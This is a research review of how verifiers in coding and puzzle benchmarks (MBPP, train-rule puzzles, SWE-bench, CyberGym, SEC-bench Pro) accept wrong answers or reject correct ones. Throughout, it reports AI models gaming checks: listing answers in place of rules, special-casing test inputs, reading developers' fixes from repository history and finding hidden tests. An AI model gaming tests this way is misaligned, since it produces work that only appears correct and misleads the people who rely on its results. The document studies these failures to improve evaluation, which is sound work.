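The MBPP errors probably resemble "Certainly" more than "python". A program that passes three tests and fails on a rare input is mostly right, and the habits that produce it also produce correct programs, so rewarding it does little harm to the skill the task was meant to teach. This is an inference from the kind of program involved, since Zhang did not measure conditional advantage.

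### Listing the answers instead of the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the model has to state a universal claim itself. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and the direction each train travels, and asks for a rule that explains the directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gives the correct direction for every train.

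A list of answers such as "train0 goes east" also passes. It gets every listed train right but doesn't classify any other train. GPT-5-mini sometimes submitted such a list openly. GPT-5 submitted one written as a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another, and so on through the puzzle.

Helff and colleagues rename the objects in the puzzle and test the same answer again to separate rules from lists. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, while colours, other properties and directions stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names matches nothing. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

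Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table shows results for the 250 hardest, and the hacked share is calculated from the other two columns. The effort settings control how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Puzzles solved with a rule that survives renaming | Accepted shortcuts | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
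| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |

Almost all the answers the verifier accepted from GPT-5 nano on these puzzles were lists. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini find both rules and shortcuts. Over all 1,000 puzzles, its shortcuts rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

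Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the eight models they class as trained without it produced none. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The OLMo project is openly documented, and two of its three models in the comparison also produced no shortcuts, although they were trained with RLVR. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had a longer RLVR run and produced 13 shortcuts.

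Helff and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward for passing the test on the original puzzle and the other for passing it on the renamed one. They scored both copies on both versions. In the first copy, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero. They ran each training setup only once, but a gap that large in only one copy is hard to attribute to chance.

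Renaming the trains catches answers that rely on their names, but it does not establish the universal claim, because the renamed trains have the same properties as the originals. An answer can pass both checks by listing the eastbound trains by a peculiarity of each, such as a red car on one and a short car on another. A gap near zero between the two checks therefore shows only that the model stopped relying on names.

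### Why one shortcut spread and the other did not

Both experiments rewarded a model for passing a finite check used as a proxy for a universal claim. The share of hacked answers stayed flat on MBPP but grew on the train puzzles, most likely because listing names works on every puzzle, so each reward for it makes the model more likely to do it again. The "Python" hack, which worked on every sum, also spread. The wrong MBPP programs had no such common method. If a program passes one exercise despite mishandling an empty list, the same mistake is rewarded on the next exercise only if the tests there also omit that case.

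According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training can only change how often a model gives responses that it already gives sometimes. A shortcut must therefore occur by chance before training can make it more common, which may be why the gap on the train puzzles took 250 steps to appear. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm from a verifier error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

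The difference between the experiments could have other causes. Helff and colleagues trained a model almost five times as large as Zhang's, and their puzzles were so hard that honest work earned little reward. No one has yet varied only how reusable a shortcut is. Gupta and Joshi also point out that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so some patterns that look general may be specific to Qwen models.

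A reusable shortcut does not always spread during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable verifier. Some exploits only required adding a particular string in a comment. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn the exploits unless the prompt told them to look for them. The gap between the exploitable verifiers' rewards and those of a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that the weak tests had missed. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, and without being asked to hack, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models exploited about 25% of new cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

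This explanation could also apply to crash oracles. The stray character that triggered `decode_char` in Naptime's benchmark crashed several different programs. A model rewarded for any crash could learn to try that character on every program, although each crash would be real.

### Longer training and longer tasks

Hacking grows in some training runs, most clearly when a model can tamper with its tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when models began to cheat, their true performance stopped improving or fell, and they went on to cheat on programming exercises from other collections. Gupta and Joshi report that cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of responses. The cheating often came from earlier training. When six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained a hack, two of them started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without those examples,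 two of eight models learned to cheat.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) distinguishes passive false positives, which arise from gaps in the tests, from active ones, which an agent obtains by seeking out leaked information. Zhang's flat curves concern the passive kind. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model's ability grows, because a stronger model finds weaknesses that a weaker one missed. Zhang's experiments cannot test that claim because they use small models on short exercises, and Zhang restricts the findings to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for no more than 800 steps.

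Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack less. GPT-5 used far fewer shortcuts on the train puzzles than its smaller versions, and *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking on large programming projects, also found that less capable models hacked more. But GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when given more reasoning effort. A more capable model may need shortcuts less often but be better at finding them when it does.

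Task length has a clearer effect. *SpecBench* measures hacking as a gap, in percentage points, that an agent's validation score does not reveal. The worst gap was 21 points among projects whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points, the largest possible, among those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that trend, so it poorly predicts how much hacking a single run will contain. These figures come from models that had already been trained, so they do not show what would happen if such projects supplied the reward in training.

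Agents can have more opportunities to cheat without earning more reward for it. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take an agent hours, reports that agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks in its audit but earned no reward from them. Some exploits took more than 30 steps, and the attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest work on the same task.

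## Repository tests that err in both directions

Coding agents also work on whole repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and it submits a patch, a set of code changes. The agent passes if the patched code passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix, which is called the *reference patch* or gold patch.

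OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests in each task. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent must pass all the tests without seeing them.

Training tasks are built in much the same way. The pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* splits a developer's change into a fix and its tests, restores the old code, and keeps the grading script only if the old code fails it and the fixed code passes. This checks the script against one wrong program and one correct one, but a reliable verifier has to reject every wrong program and accept every correct one.

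In the constructed example, the tests could only err by accepting wrong programs, because every expected output came from the specification. Repository tests come from people who had already written a fix. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, compare the behaviour $T$ that the tests check, the behaviour $Q$ that the task description requires, and the behaviour $G$ of the reference patch. They assume that

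$$T \subseteq Q \subseteq G.$$

A wrong patch can then pass if its faults lie in $Q$ but outside $T$. Developers who test their own fix may also check choices that the description never mentions. Part of $T$ then lies outside $Q$, so a patch that does everything the description requires can fail. The same task can have both problems.

### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified have tests that accept a wrong patch. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems and filtered out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Rajan took the first 50 in the dataset's order and dropped one whose reference patch did not pass in the audit's setup. The remaining 49 come from only two projects, the astronomy library astropy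 and the web framework Django.

An attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which were labelled as the fix it must not submit. It proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and Rajan ran the ones it was confident in.

A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference patch. A text comparison found the patches that copied the reference. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue describes. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference patch, discarded any input whose result varied, and then ran it on the attacker's patch. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference patch on some input.

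| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 32 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 24 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The comparison lowered Sonnet 4's score from 28.6% to 22.4%. The model passed 14 tasks, but on three of them every passing patch was the reference fix. The paper's first version, from June 2026, had counted those three.

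Many of the remaining patches used *special-casing*, handling the particular cases that a check uses instead of the general behaviour. One Django patch set the database's security options only when it saw the literal file name from the test. Another returned the bytes `memoryview` for every `memoryview` input, whatever its contents. An astropy patch checked which function had called it and applied the fix only inside two named tests.

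Other patches are harder to judge. The reference patch for one Django issue returns an empty result for any empty collection of fields, but the attacker's patch does so only for an empty list, the case described in the issue. A patch that behaves differently may also be a valid alternative fix. The rate for Sonnet 4 is 16.3% if only patches that a person read and labelled as hacks are counted. But the probes can miss differences, so even the rates in the table could be too low for a given attacker.

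The rise from 22.4% to 57.8% came from a better attacker, since the tests stayed the same. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks, and the three runs together hacked 35 distinct tasks. A hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, much as the failure rate that matters in a crash search depends on the model's next guess.

The attacker also saw an excerpt from the reference patch, which a model in training would not see. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0% of tasks, and 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix. When a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes may be the fix itself, or the model may have memorised it. Sonnet 5.5 still saw the tests and had instructions to cheat, so 32.0% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would hack the tests.

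Rajan also used Sonnet 4 to attack R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments drawn from real repositories. Of 20 sampled tasks, 16 gave a usable result, and an exploit passed on four of those. On two of the four, the attacker's declared strategy matched the developers' fix. The run had saved only excerpts of the exploits, so Rajan could not probe them and reports a range of two to four hackable tasks out of 16.

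### What trained agents submitted

Attacks show only what the tests permit, so to see what agents actually do, Rajan examined the data used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The data consists of 5,016 recorded agent sessions. Each was included because its patch passed the task's tests, so the tests selected the training examples much as a reward would.

Rajan probed 873 of these patches, one per task, all of which differed in text from the reference. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed that 19.4% and judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. A second model reviewed the same patches without seeing the first verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and added 32 more. Both models therefore judged 6.4% of the 873 to be wrong and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong,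 but no person labelled any of them.

One wrong fix skipped the exact path the test checks. Another detected the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table the agent had written. The 6.9% is close to the roughly 7% hacked share that Zhang's audit left on short Python exercises, though the two audits used different methods.

The same analysis of 485 patches from R2E-Gym's released training data found 26 wrong fixes (5.4%). One set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, although the option involved exists to prevent that. In a sample of 384 rewarded attempts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces dataset, models judged nine (2.3%) to be wrong. In two of these, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change, so a patch could earn full reward without addressing the issue.

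These rates depend heavily on who decides what counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, twice on every task of SWE-bench Verified and on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer tasks. For each passing patch, an auditing agent wrote tests for requirements it suspected the patch had missed. It kept only tests that the reference patch passed and the submitted patch failed. Another agent then checked whether the task description called for the tested behaviour. The audit rejected 61 of 805 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (7.6%) and 219 of 751 on SWE-Bench Pro (29.2%).

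On a third benchmark, DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. The two studies used patches from different sets of models, and Rajan's procedure, which required three model reviews to agree, gives a lower bound. Still, the estimates differ by a factor of almost fifty, on a benchmark whose developers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. Running the code shows whether two patches behave differently, but a reader of the task description must decide whether the difference matters.

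Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty, but weak tests don't explain most of that gap. The hackable tasks all came from those Sonnet 5.5 managed to pass, and the tasks it failed are hard to pass by any means. Rajan pooled three runs of Sonnet 5.5's attacks, compared equally passable tasks and still found a difference ($p = 0.014$), which the paper calls real but modest.

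### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for the opposite error. The audit covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the ones they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a *narrow* test that enforces details of one implementation. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add type hints to generated diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test checks its behaviour.

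*Wide* tests, which check functionality that the description leaves out, appeared in 18.8% of the problems. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

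The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3 found hard, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The other 362 may contain more, but probably at a lower rate, because an unfair test makes a problem hard to pass. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same pattern in a set of training tasks, where the tasks that a Qwen model never solved included a much larger proportion of poor ones than the tasks it solved often. Choosing the hardest tasks for training therefore also selects for bad tests.

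OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

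A task counts as "broken" here if its tests are too strict, its description omits what the tests require or points towards the wrong behaviour, or its tests cover so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The 30% therefore combines false positives and false negatives, and does not mean that benchmark scores or rewards rise or fall by 30%.

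The best model score on the same 731 tasks was 80.3%. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks were broken, that model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the total. Low coverage was the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks, so the model must also have passed at least 5% that had some other main fault, such as a requirement it had no fair way of knowing.

A model can pass tests that require unstated details by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible in its audit. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later Django release. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks.

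### When honest work cannot pass

Rejecting correct patches also raises the hacked share of accepted patches, even if the tests accept no additional wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 submissions to a task include 300 correct patches, 690 that fail, and 10 that special-case the tests. Fair tests would accept 310 patches, with a hacked share of 3.2%. If the tests also check for a function name that the description omits and only one correct patch in 50 uses, they accept six correct patches and the same 10 hacks, so the hacked share is 62.5%.

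Training amplifies this. Under GRPO, the algorithm in Zhang's experiments, a passing program gets an advantage of 1 when half of its group of eight passes. If it is the only one to pass, the mean reward is $1/8$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, and the advantage is

$$\frac{1-\tfrac18}{\sqrt7/8}=\sqrt7\approx 2.6.$$

A task that no honest attempt passes therefore has no effect on training until one attempt special-cases the test. That attempt then gets the largest advantage the algorithm can give a passing program, and training makes the seven honest failures less likely.

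ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, alters each task so that no program can satisfy both the specification and the tests, according to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). A model can therefore pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Nobody has to judge individual patches, the step on which audits of DeepSWE disagreed. But the benchmark measures only what a model does when no honest solution exists, and most tasks in real benchmarks have one.

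*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures the more common situation, where a task has both a shortcut and an honest solution. The 13 models it tested exploited between 0% and 13.9% of the tasks. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants. The paper suggests that training has suppressed hacking only when an honest solution is achievable. A badly written test can make an honest solution unachievable even in an otherwise easy task.

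An agent can special-case a test only if it knows something about it, which hidden tests are meant to prevent. Where some tests were visible, the Qwen Team found signs of overfitting to them in 30% of a model's training attempts. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so overfitting did not clearly help. This doesn't show that overfitting lowers the chance of passing, since agents may resort to it on tasks they would have failed anyway.

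Removing the bad tasks appears to help. The Qwen Team built an agent that explores a task's repository and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. A model trained only on tasks the agent approved scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench than one trained without this filtering, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

### Weak tests and deliberate exploits

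A wrong patch that passes by luck needs a different repair from one an agent designed to pass. Luo and colleagues separate the two by reading the record of the agent's actions. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent did not demonstrate the ability the task was meant to measure. They count an unearned pass as a deliberate violation only if the record shows a concrete way around the evaluation, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it, and a connection to the grade.

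In one violation, a user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code that the agent was supposed to compute from an image. The agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce a code with those six characters. In another case, an agent passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The pass was unearned, but the record showed no sign that the agent tried to deceive the grader.

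Language models made these judgements for 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks, and a second model challenged each verdict. To check the verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Deliberate violations | Other unearned passes |
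|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% | 0% |

Almost all of GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes reflect weak verification, and stricter tests could remove them. Stricter tests would hardly matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose unearned passes were mostly deliberate. Its main exploit was reading the developers' fix in the repository's stored history, and a copied fix passes any test that the reference patch passes.

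The sharp fall in violations among the newest models is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to the repository history or the internet, so these models may have had fewer opportunities to copy. The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that others had exploited. But among the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the violation rate fell from 66.7% to 11.1%, so differences in which tasks the models passed explain only a small part of the drop.

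Luo and colleagues' figure of 1.9% for weak verification with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably too low. They count a pass as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it, and a judge reading the record can overlook a missing case that a new test would expose. Yao and colleagues' new tests rejected 29.2% of the same model's passing patches on SWE-Bench Pro, although in a different agent setup.

Blocking one way to get the answer may leave another available. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command that an agent had used to read the fix from the repository's history, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. The Qwen Team uses both monitoring and filtering. With both in place, the share of tasks that its model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across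 three versions of SWE-bench, and the share it passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

### Adding tests without rejecting correct work

To strengthen weak test suites, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests that would fail on known exploits, and ran each test on the reference patch before accepting it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch.

Rajan examined six failing tests that a model acting as judge had endorsed. Some contained programming errors, such as passing the same argument twice. Others were wrong about the software, including one that asserted that Django's `escape()` function decodes characters, when it encodes them. If such a test had gone into the suite, it would have rejected every correct patch, making a task that was too easy to hack impossible to solve honestly.

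The judge was also unreliable at deciding whether a test stopped an exploit. Execution could check 61 of the cases where it classified a test as doing so. The judge was right in 31 of them. In 14, the test failed on the reference patch, and in 16, it accepted both the exploit and the reference patch. In the run without the check on the reference patch, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, and execution confirmed one.

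Requiring a new test to pass on the reference patch removes the worst mistakes, but it shows only that the test accepts one correct solution. One DeepSWE task asks a program to write its output to a file whose name follows a colon. The reference patch also handles file names that contain a colon, which the description does not address. A test of that case would pass on the reference but reject many reasonable patches. Yao and colleagues try to exclude such tests by having the reviewing agent judge them against the description alone.

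The difficulty returns when Yao and colleagues reuse tests to save money, running every test that exposes one patch on all other patches for the same task. This cheaper version found 72.4% of the faulty patches that the full audit had found, at about 15% of the cost. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the patches that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions. The reference can also depart from the task. Rajan's review found 15 cases in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data where the rewarded patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

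Human effort has not eliminated the problem either. SWE-Bench Pro's developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from that version with Sonnet 5.5 and hacked 23. One accepted patch rewrote database queries by looking them up in a table of the 16 queries the tests used.

Rajan wrote a test for each of the 23 that accepts the reference patch and rejects the hack. Such tests might also reject correct patches, but how many is harder to establish. On DeepSWE, Rajan ran the tests written for the 12 confirmed wrong patches on all 437 passing patches that leaderboard models had submitted for the same tasks. The tests rejected 31, and no one has reviewed the 19 that were not already known to be wrong.

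## CyberGym: a crash that must vanish after the patch

Like SWE-bench, CyberGym depends on the developers' own fix, but it runs the agent's answer on both the vulnerable and the fixed software. *CyberGym* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each task, the agent gets the source code from before the fix and a written description of the bug. It must produce a PoC, here a single file that triggers the bug when the vulnerable program reads it. The agent can test files on the vulnerable program to see whether they crash it, but it cannot see or run the fixed version. The best agents in 2025 solved about 20% of the tasks.

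### One input, two builds

The *twin-build check* runs the submitted file $x$ on two builds of the program, $V$ from before the developers' patch and $F$ from after it. The agent earns credit if

$$V \text{ crashes on } x \quad\text{and}\quad F \text{ does not crash on } x.$$

Requiring $V$ to crash excludes files that trigger nothing, and requiring $F$ not to crash excludes crashes that the patch did not affect. A stray character that trips an assertion, as happened with `decode_char` in Naptime's benchmark, would crash both builds and receive no reward.

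The check also solves a problem from the constructed example, where the author wanted to reward finding bug B but almost all the reward went to finding bug A. Suppose $F$ adds the missing check for an empty record and leaves bug A alone. Every overlong record then crashes both builds, so only the empty record earns credit.

A claim that the patch is correct would cover every input, but "$F$ does not crash" concerns only $x$, and a run on $x$ settles it. The combined claim is

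$$\exists x:\ V \text{ fails on } x \text{ and } F \text{ does not},$$

which is still existential, with $x$ as its witness.

In the run that Ding and Wu (2026) analysed in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, the grader counted an exit code of 0 or a timeout as no crash, and any other ending as a crash. A patched program that hangs on the file therefore passes as fixed. An assertion failure or running out of memory can count as a crash on $V$ without any sanitizer report.

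A nearly correct PoC fails CyberGym's check, whereas a nearly correct program often passes its unit tests. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested twelve configurations of Qwen models that fit on a single graphics card, running each three times on ten CyberGym tasks. One task needs a malformed image in the MNG format, which must begin with the byte 8A. In 13 of the 36 runs on this task, the model never wrote a file with the right opening, and all 13 failed. One of them submitted 243 different files, all starting with 89, the first byte of the related PNG format. Almost every run had correctly named the vulnerable function and the missing check, but CyberGym scores only the PoC.

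Two of the ten tasks require much less. Their known crashing input is an empty file, and García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that almost any submission would pass. The agents solved these two tasks in 68 of 72 runs. Those verdicts may all be correct, but a model rewarded for such passes would learn little about finding bugs.

### Patches that fix more or less than the named bug

A pass shows that the two builds behave differently on $x$. The task's author wants to know whether $x$ triggers the described bug, and a pass shows that only if the builds differ by exactly the fix for that bug.

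In the constructed example, if the task named bug B but $F$ also repaired bug A, all 54 overlong records would crash $V$ but not $F$ and earn credit for the wrong bug. If the task instead named bug A and the developers' patch mistakenly refused only records longer than 210 characters, records of 202 to 210 characters would still overflow the buffer in $F$, and the check would reject nine of the 54 correct answers.

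Ding and Wu found both kinds of error in CyberGym. One task concerns a buffer overflow in HarfBuzz, a text layout library, in code that reads tables for substituting one character shape for another. The model GLM-5.3 submitted a font with no such table, which crashed $V$ through an unchecked index in a different part of the library. The developers had also fixed that index by the time of the fixed build, in a change unrelated to the task's patch, so $F$ did not crash and the submission passed even though it had triggered a different bug.

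In a task from rawspeed, a library for camera images, the program could read past the end of a row of pixels. The developers' patch added the missing check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. GLM-5.3 wrote a file that crashed $V$ exactly where the original crash report had. The file also crashed $F$ in the same function, apparently through the green pixels, so CyberGym's check rejected a correct answer.

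### How often the check was wrong

Ding and Wu let GLM-5.3 attempt every task once, with a four-hour limit, and then checked whether each final PoC had triggered the intended bug, meaning the one behind the crash report that comes with the task. The agent does not see this report in CyberGym's standard setting. They counted as hits the 782 accepted PoCs whose error type and three project functions nearest the crash matched the report. For nearly all the others, they had a language model read the crash reports and source code and judge whether the cause was the same.

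| Final PoC | Intended bug | Another bug | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed only $V$ (accepted) | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Crashed both builds (rejected) | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |

For the remaining 72 tasks, the model produced no file that crashed $V$.

The hacked share is 6.9% (89 of 1,286), or 7.7% if all the unclear cases were wrong. If the grader had accepted every crash of $V$, the share would have been 14.8% (213 of 1,435). Running the second build removed 124 of the 213 wrong answers, but it also rejected 20 of the 1,207 PoCs that hit the intended bug, or 1.7%.

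No person has independently checked the verdicts behind these figures. Two different bugs can crash in the same functions, so some of the 782 matches may be wrong, which would make the hacked share too low. The language model may also have counted one bug as two, which would make the share too high.

Ding and Wu also audited the tasks, comparing each crash report with the description, the patch and both versions of the source code. They found a conflict in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). In 178 of these, part of the intended bug remains in the fixed version, in a bounds check that is too weak, a second copy of the faulty code, or a neighbouring branch like the one for green pixels. *CyberGym* had reported only 18 incomplete patches, which its developers found by running agents' PoCs on patched programs.

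| Result of the audit | Tasks | PoC crashed both builds | Accepted PoCs | Accepted for another bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict found | 1,169 | 5.5% | 1,052 | 3.7% |
| Fixed version keeps a bug that fits the description | 205 | 28.3% | 147 | 12.9% |
| Description and patch both concern another bug | 110 | 20.0% | 70 | 40.0% |
| Misleading description | 14 | 28.6% | 9 | 33.3% |
| Unrelated patch file | 9 | 11.1% | 8 | 0% |

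A language model did most of this audit. Its two independent rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts decided the other 107. Reviewers examined 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the labels and changed two, both cases where the model had reported a nonexistent conflict. The categories also differ in project and difficulty, so the table does not show how much repairing the tasks would change the scores.

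In tasks where the audit found nothing wrong, 39 accepted PoCs still triggered another bug, so correcting the descriptions and patches would not remove every false positive. One of the 110 tasks whose description concerns another bug comes from the tracing tool perfetto. Its description discusses how a function handles return values, but the crash happened in unrelated code. An agent that follows the description will look for the wrong bug, and the check will accept its PoC if $F$ happens to fix that bug.

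### A strict rule and a model judge

Most of CyberGym's programs take a file through a small test harness. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses larger targets: 207 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of vulnerability to look for and what error to expect, and must write a JavaScript or C program that triggers the bug. Lee and colleagues ran each program on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and compared several ways of judging the results.

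Lee and colleagues' twin-build rule is stricter than CyberGym's. It requires a crash on the vulnerable version and a clean exit on the fixed one, so a timeout on the fixed version fails, although CyberGym would accept it. The targets also differ. A CyberGym harness usually exits with code 0 when it refuses a malformed file, but a JavaScript engine that safely refuses a script may stop with an ordinary error and a nonzero code, which the strict rule treats like a crash. The rule also rejects a PoC if the run on the fixed version fails for technical reasons, or if the patch left part of the bug in place. Lee and colleagues do not count these causes separately, so their results overstate how often CyberGym would reject a correct PoC.

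In the strongest run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 106 of the Linux tasks. The strict rule credited 52 tasks, two of them wrongly, and missed 56 that the model had solved.

Lee and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether the crash came from the intended bug, based on the output from all three versions, the PoC's code and the task details. The table totals the results for six agents on all three targets. The correct total is 464 solved tasks, counting each agent's attempt separately.

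| Verifier | Credited | False positives | False negatives | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash on the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 | 20.1% |
| Strict twin-build rule | 289 | 29 | 204 | 10.0% |
| Model judge | 455 | 4 | 13 | 0.9% |

The researchers counted the correct PoCs by reviewing every one that the model judge had accepted and every rejected one that had crashed the vulnerable version. This covers every PoC that could be correct, but the researchers apparently knew the judge's verdicts, which may have biased the review in its favour. None of the agents had been trained against the judge. A model rewarded for the judge's approval might learn to write incorrect PoCs that the judge accepts, a weakness that running a program on two builds does not have.

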